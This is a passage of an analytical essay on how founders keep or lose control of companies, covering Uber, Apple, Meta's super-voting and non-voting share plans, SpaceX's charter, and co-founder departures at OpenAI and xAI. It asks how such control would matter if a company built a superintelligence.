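One source of pressure was publicity. Kalanick said in court papers that he resigned under duress after Benchmark threatened a public campaign against him, and that its partners gave him hours to sign, according to Fortune's *Uber Co-Founder Travis Kalanick Calls Benchmark Lawsuit a 'Fabrication'* (2017). Benchmark said that because of the promises he made that day, it held back from joining other large shareholders in public action to remove him. Although they were opponents in court, both sides described a public fight as the alternative to his signing.

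Such a fight would have hurt Uber because it was a private company that raised money from investors and was trying to fill several top jobs. Axios suggested that Kalanick might have realised how hard fundraising and recruiting would become if a large group of shareholders publicly declared no confidence in him. It also said that one of his allies on the board might have changed sides, though nobody seems to have confirmed that.

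Benchmark could also go to court over the three board seats that protected Kalanick. It argued that he had obtained them by fraud, because he had hidden Uber's problems from the shareholders who approved the seats. A ruling in Benchmark's favor would have eliminated the seats. Kalanick called the fraud claim a fabrication and said Benchmark had known about the events behind it. No court ruled on the claim, but in June 2017 he had to consider the risk of losing.

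Travis Kalanick gave up less than Uber's investors wanted. Two days after resigning, he left the board seat reserved for the chief executive and appointed himself to one of the three other seats he controlled. He then refused to sign an amended voting agreement that would have made his promise about independent directors binding. Benchmark sued him on August 10, asking the court to cancel all three seats. Its demand to cancel the one he had taken seems inconsistent with the June letter, in which Benchmark and the other investors had told him to keep a seat for himself.

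The removal also had drawbacks for Benchmark. Venture capitalists compete to invest in new companies, and founders may avoid a firm that has forced out another founder. Fortune (2017) reported that the day after Benchmark sued, three other Uber investors asked it to give up its board seat and sell most of its shares. Benchmark eventually dropped the case as part of a deal that brought in SoftBank as a new Uber investor.

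Almost all of the pressure on Kalanick came from Uber's need for other people's money, labour and goodwill. A company with a superintelligence might need much less of all three. A founder with Kalanick's rights over the board could then ignore a letter from investors demanding his resignation, and their only remaining option would be to sue.

### Why Sculley ended up in charge

Someone has to be able to run the company after the founder leaves. In 1985 Apple's directors had Sculley, who had already been CEO for two years. In 1997 they had Jobs, who was already working at Apple. Uber's investors had no successor ready, which may be why so much of their letter was about the search for one. The company eventually hired an outsider, Dara Khosrowshahi.

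The staff also have to accept the change. When Jobs told his aides on May 24 that he was resigning, one of them resigned immediately, but most of Apple's managers went on working for Sculley. If they had left in large numbers, the board might have had to reconsider. Jobs, too, could not have displaced Sculley without managers willing to follow him, and two of the most important ones wouldn't take sides. If a superintelligence had obeyed one of the two men, the managers' loyalties would have mattered much less.

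Saverin's loss at Facebook mostly benefited his co-founders, but Jobs had no co-founder left at Apple in 1985 to benefit from his. Wayne had left nine years earlier, and Wozniak, who left that February, was an engineer who had not been competing to run the company. The founders had long held only a minority of the shares, so the decision belonged to a board on which outside investors had strong influence. Jobs had also already helped to make Sculley, a professional manager, chief executive. Once the directors decided that the chief executive should really be in charge, Sculley needed only to use the authority he already had.

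## How super-voting shares make one founder irremovable

Aran and Pollman write that Jobs's removal from Apple led many later founders to negotiate for super-voting shares. A founder with enough of these shares can choose the directors alone and replace any board that tries to dismiss them.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a founder owns a fraction e of a company's N shares, each of the founder's shares carries k votes, and everyone else's shares carry one. The founder casts keN votes and the others cast (1 − e)N. The N cancels, so the founder's fraction of the votes is

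ke / (ke + 1 − e)

The founder has a majority if ke is greater than 1 − e, which rearranges to

e > 1 / (k + 1)

If every share carries one vote, a founder needs more than half the shares to outvote everyone else. If the founder's shares alone carry ten votes each, the usual number, the founder needs just over one-eleventh of the shares, or 9.1%. With 20 votes each, the threshold is 4.8%. Jobs held 11.3% of Apple in June 1985. If his shares alone had carried ten votes each, he would have had 56% of the votes and could have replaced the directors who took the Macintosh division away from him.

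Zuckerberg owns 13.4% of Meta in ten-vote shares, so the formula gives him 1.34 / (1.34 + 0.866), or 60.7% of the votes. The actual figure is 60.6%, according to *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026).

Dilution can end such a majority, but slowly. If the company issues x new one-vote shares for every existing share, the founder keeps a majority until x reaches (k + 1)e − 1. For Zuckerberg that limit is 0.474, so Meta could issue 47 new shares for every 100 it already has. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reported, citing a company filing, that Meta could have raised about $700 billion this way before he lost his majority. That matches the 47-per-100 limit if Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion.

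Founders lose voting power quickly when they sell shares. Super-voting shares normally become ordinary ones when sold, so for each share the founder loses ten votes and the buyer gains one. Zuckerberg would lose his voting majority after selling shares worth 4.3% of Meta, about a third of his stake.

### How Zuckerberg built his majority

In 2009 Facebook converted its existing shares into ten-vote Class B shares and created one-vote Class A shares for later buyers. This gave Zuckerberg no advantage over the other early holders, who also had ten votes per share. When Facebook filed to go public in early 2012, he owned about 28% of the company but controlled about 57% of the votes. Most of the difference came from shares whose early holders had given him proxies to vote them, as Saverin had done in 2004.

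Many of those early holders later sold, which cut their shares from ten votes each to one. Zuckerberg kept more of his. A few years after the listing he controlled over 61% of the votes, according to Davis Polk's *Facebook Settles Lawsuit Regarding Non-Employee Director Compensation* (2016). His stake has roughly halved since 2012, but his share of the votes has risen slightly. When a whole founding group holds super-voting shares, control tends to concentrate in whoever sells last, even if nobody tries to push the others out.

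#### The plan of 2016

Zuckerberg then wanted to keep control of Facebook while selling most of his stake to pay for charitable work. In 2016 he asked the company's directors to create non-voting shares that he could sell instead of his Class B shares. The board agreed, and shareholders approved the plan in a vote where Zuckerberg himself held a majority of the votes.

Other investors sued, and Zuckerberg dropped the plan for non-voting shares in 2017. According to Bloomberg News' *Facebook to pay US$67.5M in fees in non-voting shares suit* (2018), the investors' lawyers asked for $129 million in fees for defeating the plan and accepted $67.5 million, and the deal spared Zuckerberg from testifying about why he had withdrawn it.

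A pension fund then sued the directors over how they had handled the plan. Zuckerberg already had the votes to approve it, so the other shareholders' main protection was a special board committee that was supposed to negotiate with him on their behalf. According to the fund, the director Marc Andreessen coached Zuckerberg during a committee meeting by texting him which of his arguments were working. One message read, "The committee wants to do this."

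#### The plan of October 2026

Nine years later, Meta's board approved non-voting shares again. On January 19, 2027, Meta plans to give every shareholder one non-voting Class C share for each share they own. Everyone will still own the same percentage of the company, but half of each stake will be shares the holder can sell without losing votes.

The shareholders suing to stop the plan say, citing Meta's own filing, that Zuckerberg asked in August for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package. The board's special committee called this excessive. It offered a dividend to cover his tax bill if California passed a proposed tax on billionaires, and they eventually settled on one share instead of 20, with the possibility of more later.

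If Meta issues c non-voting shares for every existing share and Zuckerberg sells all the non-voting shares he receives, his economic stake falls from e to e/(1 + c), while his share of the votes stays at about 60.6%.

| Non-voting shares issued per existing share | Zuckerberg's stake if he sold all of his | Smallest stake that could carry a majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 4.5% |
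| 20 | 0.64% | 0.43% |

Zuckerberg can't sell all the shares at once. Dina estimates that he could sell about $23.8 billion worth immediately. A contract called the Founder Alignment Agreement restricts the rest. It also provides for further dividends of Class C shares, but only if Meta's share price reaches very high targets and certain other conditions hold. The deal also depends on Zuckerberg staying for eight years, according to *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta's board to stay in California* (Barrett, 2026).

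Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), its notice to shareholders, gives several reasons for the plan. Meta could use the new shares to raise money, pay employees and buy other companies without diluting anyone's votes. It could also keep avoiding the cost of paying Zuckerberg in cash or stock.

He could have sold enough ten-vote stock to pay the tax bill and still kept his majority. If Meta was worth $1.5 trillion, the $23.8 billion bill equaled about 1.6% of the company, and selling that much stock would have left him with about 57% of the votes. The plan helps him more over the long run, because he could sell Class C shares, and Meta could issue them to raise money, without reducing his share of the votes.

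Shareholder approval took one day and required no meeting. On October 20, seven of Zuckerberg's holding companies, which together held 56.1% of the votes, signed a written consent. Meta told the other shareholders that it needed no further approval and asked them not to send in their votes.

### What shareholders and courts can still do

The other shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg, because together they hold only 39.4% of the votes. They submit proposals anyway, partly to embarrass the board. In its *Shareholder Rebuttal to Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Opposition Statement* (2026), ICCR, a coalition of investors, asked Meta to move to one vote per share within about seven years. According to a summary by Boardroom Alpha, Meta's management replied that its share structure lets it focus on the long term and that a lead independent director and independent committees provide oversight.

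Another proposal, described by ICCR (2026), asked Meta to publish vote results separately for each class of share. The totals can make opposition look weak. If Zuckerberg votes all his shares against a proposal and it gets 30% of the total, about 76% of the other votes were in favour. Publishing the split would not change any result, but directors would find it harder to blame a proposal's defeat on a lack of shareholder interest.

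#### Suing over the new shares

Shareholders can also go to court. On October 27, 2026, two union pension funds and two individual investors sued Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery to block the Class C plan. Their main claims, according to Dina, are that Zuckerberg "bullied" the special committee by threatening to leave California and to block any new issue of voting shares, and that the threat to leave was empty because the proposed tax would apply to anyone who lived in the state on January 1, 2026.

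They also say that the committee's three members, Robert Kimmitt, Charlie Songhurst and Tony Xu, were not independent of Zuckerberg. One piece of evidence is that Xu gave at least $2 million to a political committee fighting the tax. This suggests that Xu disliked the tax as much as Zuckerberg did, but it doesn't show that Xu depended on him.

Since Delaware's 2025 amendments, the committee's approval alone can protect a deal like this one, which is why its independence matters so much. The court also presumes that a director is independent if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's test of independence, and plaintiffs need substantial, specific facts to overcome this presumption. In *Rutledge v. Clearway*, the state's Supreme Court rejected opponents' argument that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken power from the Court of Chancery.

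Meta says the committee was independent and backed the plan unanimously. If the court agrees and finds that the directors were properly informed, the suit will probably fail, however much Zuckerberg gains from the plan. The investors who fought the 2016 plan had a stronger legal position.

#### The privacy settlement

Courts can also make directors pay for harm to the company. In April 2018 a Facebook shareholder, Karen Sbriglio, filed a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Several pension funds later joined her. They argued that Zuckerberg and other directors had let Facebook violate a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, which led to a $5 billion payment in 2019. They also claimed the board had agreed to that payment partly to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, according to Bloomberg Law's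 *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025). The directors denied all the claims.

The trial began on July 16, 2025, and the two sides agreed on a settlement the next morning. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025) lists the terms. If the court approved, Meta would receive $190 million, strengthen its whistleblower programme, adopt a code of conduct for directors and stop Zuckerberg from deciding whether other directors had conflicts of interest. The court made no findings about who was right.

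This was a real cost, and the change to the conflicts policy took away a power that Zuckerberg should probably never have had. But the case lasted more than seven years, and he kept all his votes and stayed chairman and chief executive. A similar suit might be harder to bring today. Before the main case got going, some of the plaintiffs had used a Delaware law on company records to obtain 33,888 pages from Facebook. The 2025 amendments mostly limit such requests to formal papers like board minutes.

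#### Following the procedure

Even a shareholder with a majority of the votes has to exercise them formally. In 2013 Facebook's directors approved their own pay, and a shareholder sued. Zuckerberg said in a deposition and a sworn statement that he approved of the pay, and Facebook argued that this amounted to shareholder approval. Davis Polk reported that the Court of Chancery disagreed in October 2015 and refused to give the directors the protection of the business judgment rule. Facebook settled and agreed to hold a shareholder vote. Zuckerberg's side evidently became more careful about formalities, because in 2026 his holding companies signed a formal consent on the same day that determined which shareholders were entitled to notice of it.

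None of these remedies lets the other shareholders choose a new chief executive. Shareholders can use them to block an unfair deal, recover money or insist on a proper vote, but this usually takes months or years. If Zuckerberg controlled a superintelligence through Meta, the other shareholders would have the same remedies but no vote on the instructions he gave it.

### Two founders at Google and Snap

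Google popularized super-voting shares in Silicon Valley. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had hired an experienced outsider, Eric Schmidt, as chief executive, but they kept shares with ten votes each when the company listed in 2004. According to Aran and Pollman, the founders told investors in a letter that they would pursue ambitious projects that might fail or take many years to pay off.

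Page and Brin each have roughly a quarter of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and together they have a narrow majority. As long as they agree, nobody can outvote them. If they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide between them. By the same formula, two founders with ten votes per share need 9.1% of the company between them to control it. If each had 5%, they could control it together but not alone.

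Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, went further and sold shares with no votes to the public. When it listed in 2017, its founders, Evan Spiegel and Bobby Murphy, together held almost 89% of the votes, split about equally. The remaining votes belonged to earlier holders and could have decided a dispute between the two.

Some companies fix the founders' share of the votes directly, almost regardless of how much stock they own. Aran and Pollman describe a special class of stock at the software company Palantir that guarantees its co-founders at least 49.99% of the votes. Anthropic's co-founders have a special share that works similarly.

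### Elon Musk at SpaceX

Elon Musk is better protected from removal at SpaceX than Zuckerberg is at Meta. SpaceX builds rockets and satellites, and it has owned xAI, Musk's AI company, since February 2026. SpaceX offered shares to the public in June 2026.

Musk had 84.3% of the votes before the offering and expected to have 83.6% afterwards, according to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). The prospectus's share counts imply that he would own about half the company. Under the formula, someone who held half the company in ten-vote shares would have 91% of the votes. Musk has fewer because 849 million of his shares carry only one vote and other people own 8.4% of the ten-vote Class B shares.

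A quarter of Musk's 5.2 billion Class B shares are restricted stock. He has to meet performance targets and other conditions before he fully owns them, but he can already vote them, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

#### Choosing the board with 4% of the company

The charter described in that filing lets Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. They keep this right as long as any Class B share exists, whatever fraction of the total votes they hold.

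Musk can therefore control the board with a majority of the Class B shares, even without a majority of all the votes. Other people would hold about 480 million Class B shares after the offering, so he could sell the great majority of his own and still elect five directors if he kept slightly more than 480 million, about 4% of the company. He would need even fewer if the other holders sold theirs, because Class B shares turn into one-vote shares in most sales. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities.

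SpaceX can also raise money without diluting Musk's votes, because its charter authorises 10 billion non-voting shares. It had issued none of them at the time of the offering.

#### A chief executive the board can't dismiss

SpaceX's charter also takes away the board's usual power to dismiss the chief executive. Only holders of a majority of the Class B shares can remove him as director, chairman or chief executive. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), a group of fund overseers pointed out that he could lose his job only by voting against himself.

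Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the rule uncommon, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

For a founder who can replace the directors anyway, the rule might prevent only a few hours out of office, but in some situations those hours would matter a lot. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg. He could sign a consent to replace them and have the new board rehire him, but until then someone else would lawfully be in charge. If Meta had a superintelligence, that person might have time to change whose orders it followed. The rule prevents SpaceX's directors from creating such a gap in the founder's control.

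#### Fewer lawsuits

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Its proposed bylaws would require a shareholder to own at least 3% of the company to bring a derivative suit, according to *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors. At the expected price of $135 per share, that stake would be worth about $49 billion. The bylaws would also ban class actions and send disputes to a Texas business court or, failing that, to private arbitration.

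These rules would apply to both recent Meta cases. One shareholder began the privacy suit on the company's behalf, and the suit over the Class C shares is a class action.

### Whether a founder's control should expire

Super-voting shares are becoming more common. In 2025, 41% of American companies that listed their shares had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did.

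#### The case against permanent control

Bebchuk and another law professor, Kobi Kastiel, set out the best-known objection in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a founder may be the best person to run a company when it lists. But they argue that this becomes less likely over the decades, as the business changes and the founder ages, while the founder keeps the power to stay.

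The founder's incentives can get worse too, because he bears the cost of a bad decision only in proportion to his share of the company. If Zuckerberg made a mistake that cost Meta $10 billion, his own shares would lose $1.34 billion. If he had sold all his new Class C shares first, he would lose $670 million but would have had the same power to make the decision. He might also refuse to give up control even if that would help the company, because he would get only a small part of the gain and lose all the power.

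#### The defence

Supporters of super-voting shares say that founders with secure control can pursue an unusual plan for years without worrying about the next quarter's profits. They add that some founders would refuse to take their companies public without that control, and ordinary investors would then miss out on the growth. Investors who dislike the terms can pay less for the shares or invest elsewhere.

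Aran and Pollman offer a different defence, based on how often founders with strong voting rights resign under pressure. They argue that some bad founders will leave despite their voting control, and that investors can spread their money across many companies, so the gains from a company like Google may outweigh the losses from badly run ones. This may be a good reason for a pension fund to buy the shares, but it is much less reassuring if one company builds a superintelligence, because the people affected can't spread that risk and most of them never agreed to it.

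#### The evidence

Technology companies with super-voting shares have had better early stock returns. Lichtenberg reported Ritter's finding that since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of stock had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class had trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can demand the best terms, so the extra votes may reflect a company's promise rather than cause its success. Three years is also too short to test an objection about what happens over decades.

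Studies that follow companies for longer find that the advantage fades. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that dual-class companies started with higher valuations than similar single-class ones but lost that premium within about six to nine years. *Sticking Around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) reported that as dual-class companies aged, they also fell behind in profit margins, innovation and productivity.

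This fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument fairly well, though it concerns averages, and a few very successful companies could be exceptions. The studies also measure value to shareholders, and a founder who earns investors excellent returns could still be the wrong person to control a superintelligence.

#### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause in a charter turns super-voting shares into ordinary ones. It can take effect on a set date, when the founder dies or leaves, when the shares are transferred, or when the founder's stake falls below some level. SpaceX's super-voting shares lose their extra votes on most transfers, but they have no time limit.

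The Council of Institutional Investors wants super-voting shares to expire within seven years of listing, unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. Under that rule, Zuckerberg's would have expired in 2019 if the Class A holders had refused an extension. At one vote per share, his present stake would give him 13.4% of the votes, a little more than Jobs had when Apple's board sided with Sculley.

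Each class of shareholders has to vote separately on an extension, because if they all voted together, founders could use their super-voting shares to extend their super-voting rights. Bebchuk and Kastiel likewise proposed that only shareholders unconnected to the founder should vote on an extension. The charter also has to stop the founder from voting to delete the sunset clause.

A clause that ends a founder's extra votes after seven years could take effect far too late at a company that is close to building a superintelligence. The founder might control the system for most of that time, and by the end might be powerful enough to ignore the clause. A charter could instead end the extra votes once the company's AI passed a specified capability test, but a founder who wanted to keep control would have a strong reason to delay the test or hide the result.

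## What happens when co-founders of AI companies leave

A founding group can also shrink without anyone issuing shares or calling a vote, when founders who can't get their way in a disagreement leave and the rest keep control. AI companies have lost several co-founders this way, and many others left because they wanted to do something else. In the best-documented dispute, OpenAI's founders argued by email in 2017 about who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

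### The argument at OpenAI

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. The technology writer Siegler lists the 11 founders named in its launch announcement. Elon Musk and Sam Altman were co-chairs, Greg Brockman was chief technology officer, Ilya Sutskever was research director, and the other seven were "founding members".

The first plan for OpenAI was to share control. In June 2015, Altman suggested that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use it for the good of the world whenever that wasn't obvious. Musk agreed. Their exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails made public largely through their later lawsuit. In 2016, Musk wrote that no one company or person should control AI's power.

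By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars, mostly for computing. Altman, Brockman, Musk and Sutskever spent about six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to choose ones that made him look bad, but the emails include his terms in his own words.

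#### What Musk asked for

Musk wanted to be chief executive and own more than half of the company. Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between him and the others, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about a stake of 50% to 60%.

In an email that September, Musk proposed that the first investors, mostly himself, appoint four directors, and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever hold three more seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

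Musk would have lost his majority only if the board grew. Under his terms, adding a director required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, that meant six, so his four appointees could have blocked any addition and kept their majority. The same rule applied to removing directors. OpenAI later described these terms as a demand for absolute control, which goes further than Musk's email does, but they would have let him keep control for as long as he liked.

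#### What Brockman and Sutskever objected to

On September 20, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which Brockman also signed. Sutskever and Brockman had been close to accepting Musk's terms. They told him they would happily give up equity and make themselves easy to fire to work with him, but they had realised that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

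Musk had said he didn't want that control, but they worried that he would keep it anyway as the company got closer to AGI. They pointed out that he insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, who led Google's DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. They shared this fear, so they argued that it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

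Musk had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, the company would be "much more important than any individual". The terms under discussion also included a promise not to recruit colleagues away (a non-solicit agreement), which would have further weakened their threat to leave.

The email also criticised Altman. Brockman and Sutskever praised his judgement about strategy but said they hadn't been able to trust it fully during the negotiation. They didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and his reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

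They also criticised themselves for thinking about the money they might make in two or three years and assuming that with good enough equity they needn't worry about control. Founders may often make this mistake, because a share of the profits has an obvious value early on, while a share of control seems to matter only if the company succeeds.

#### How Musk left

Nine minutes later, by the emails' timestamps, Musk replied that he'd had enough. He would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, and his earlier offer was no longer available. Altman wrote back that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He also told Brockman and Sutskever that he needed ten days away to think about how much he could trust them.

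Musk then proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, but the team didn't want to work there. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" compared with Google, and that unless things changed he would reduce his involvement to almost nothing. He resigned as co-chair in February. The public explanation was a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work.

Musk's resignation doesn't fit the definition of an ouster very well, because nobody seems to have voted him out. He had asked for control, the others had refused, and he left rather than share it. Because OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shareholders, he kept no voting power after leaving. OpenAI later offered him equity in the for-profit arm it created in 2019, but he declined.

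### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, six years after he left. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he had given OpenAI about $38 million in its first years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of secretly turning it into a moneymaking business. The claims that reached trial were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's lawyers 
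said his donations came with no conditions and the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

The 2017 emails helped OpenAI because they show Musk supporting a for-profit company as long as he ran it. They don't settle whether Altman and Brockman broke promises about the charity.

Musk changed his demands shortly before the trial. In January 2026 he asked only for the OpenAI nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). In April he asked for any damages to go to the nonprofit instead. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status. Musk was therefore asking a judge to remove a fellow co-founder, eight years after his own departure had ended his chance to do so from inside OpenAI.

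The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. According to Fortune (2026), Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its finding. In late November, 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) still gave the May verdict as the outcome.

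Saverin got a settlement from his lawsuit, but Musk got nothing from his, mostly because he sued too late. Co-founders who leave and wait to see how a company turns out may miss the deadline for suing. This is a particular problem at AI companies, where it may take many years to learn whether control of the technology was worth fighting over.

### Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

A larger group left OpenAI nearly three years after Musk. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, resigned at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues, including his sister Daniela. Amodei has since said that the group had its own view of how to develop powerful AI safely, and that it was more productive to leave with people he trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

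None of them was among OpenAI's 11 original founders, so counts of founder departures don't include this exit. It may still have changed who had influence at OpenAI more than most founder departures did.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. Six months earlier, he had helped the board dismiss Altman, then said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned within days. In his farewell message, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely under Altman and Brockman, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. The project was Safe Superintelligence, a company that plans to build only a safe superintelligence. By September it had raised $1 billion, or $100 million per employee, according to Fortune (2024). Siegler thought its mission sounded a lot like OpenAI's original one.

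John Schulman, another of the 11, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and to return to hands-on technical work. He denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research. He soon left Anthropic for Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, according to an update to *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*.

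### How many founders are left

Two or three of OpenAI's 11 founders remain. Altman is still chief executive. Brockman went on leave in August 2024 and came back, though the South China Morning Post had already left him out of its count of remaining founders. It is unclear whether Wojciech Zaremba is still there. The newspaper listed him as remaining in 2024, but The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* counted only Altman and Brockman in 2026.

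Musk is the only founder left at xAI, which he started in 2023 with 11 others. The last two, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, left in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

| | OpenAI (11 founders) | xAI (12 founders, counting Musk) |
|---|---|---|
| Still there | Altman, Brockman, possibly Zaremba | Musk |
| Left after a dispute over control or leadership | Musk (February 2018), Sutskever (May 2024) | None known |
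| Left for other work | Karpathy (2017, and again in February 2024), Schulman (August 2024); Blackwell, Cheung, Kingma and Vagata in the early years | Kosic (2024), Szegedy (2025), Babuschkin (August 2025) |
| Left because of illness | None known | Yang (January 2026) |
| Reason unclear | None | Wu and Ba (February 2026); Dai, Pohlen and Zhang (by mid-March 2026); Kroiss and Nordeen (March 2026) |

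No founder of either company is publicly known to have been permanently dismissed. The other categories are less precise than they appear, especially for xAI, where some exits had ordinary explanations. OpenAI recruited Kyle Kosic, according to eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*, and Greg Yang had Lyme disease, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026).

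The later exits are harder to classify. The Decoder (2026) reported that Tony Wu, who had led work on xAI's main models, thanked Musk warmly when he left in February. Musk reorganised the company the same week. In March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, Fortune (2026) reported. His co-founders had built it the first time. Some of them may have resigned before he could dismiss them, or he may have quietly forced them out.

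Friendly farewells aren't strong evidence either way. People who expect to need investors, references or future colleagues have good reasons to be polite, and at OpenAI they had a financial reason as well.

### What leavers keep and what binds them

A founder who leaves normally keeps their vested shares and loses the rest. Founders usually receive all their shares at the start, so vesting works through a repurchase right, which lets the company buy back unvested shares at the price the founder paid.

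Suppose three founders each have 4 million shares that vest over four years, and one leaves after 18 months. That founder has earned 18/48 of their shares, or 1.5 million. The company can buy back the other 2.5 million, which would cost $250 at a hundredth of a cent per share. If it cancels them, 9.5 million shares remain, and the departing founder's stake falls from 33% to 16%. The other two founders' stakes rise from 33% to 42% each without either of them paying anything, which gives them a reason not to mind if someone leaves early.

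The departing co-founder can still vote the 1.5 million shares and so may keep some say in who sits on the board. Musk had no such say at OpenAI after 2018.

#### OpenAI's exit terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

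When the terms became public, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. OpenAI dropped it and released most former employees from their promises. In 2025, twelve former employees alleged in a court brief that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew.

Under ordinary vesting, employees who leave early lose their unvested equity. OpenAI's exit terms also put vested equity at risk if former employees criticized the company, however long they had worked there. Such terms matter if departures are supposed to warn outsiders that something is wrong. Sutskever's gracious farewell came about a week before OpenAI dropped the terms, so outsiders could not tell whether he meant it.

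#### Going to a competitor

A founder in California can usually leave to join or start a rival, because state law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. OpenAI faced this problem from its first day, when DeepMind was making large counteroffers to OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore such offers, since it could ask for nothing more binding.

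Trade-secret law bars people who leave a company from taking confidential material, but not from using their general skill and experience. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had poached xAI's staff and encouraged them to steal secrets, including source code. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026 and again in June. She found that asking a new employee to talk about past work was not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that xAI appealed in July.

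### Fewer people who can say no

The founders who leave tend to be the ones most likely to oppose the leader. Suppose seven founders have one vote each, and four of them support the leader. The three opponents need to persuade only one more person. If two of them resign in protest, the remaining opponent has to win over two of the leader's four supporters. Resigning may still be sensible for each person who leaves, because they can work on something else instead of continuing to lose arguments.

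In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the nonprofit had succeeded because both he and Altman were in it. They said Altman had been a real counterbalance to Musk, and that they themselves were much worse at this. When Musk left, Altman also lost a counterbalance. Altman later became chief executive, a job Brockman and Sutskever had asked him about, and has held it since, apart from a few days in 2023.

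*Only one person is left from this iconic photo* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes a picture of OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman, Murati and Sutskever. By late September 2024, Sutskever had left, Murati was leaving and Brockman was on leave. Brockman is back, but he now reports to Altman and spends most of his time writing code, according to *OpenAI* (Palazzolo), an organisation chart last updated in July 2026.

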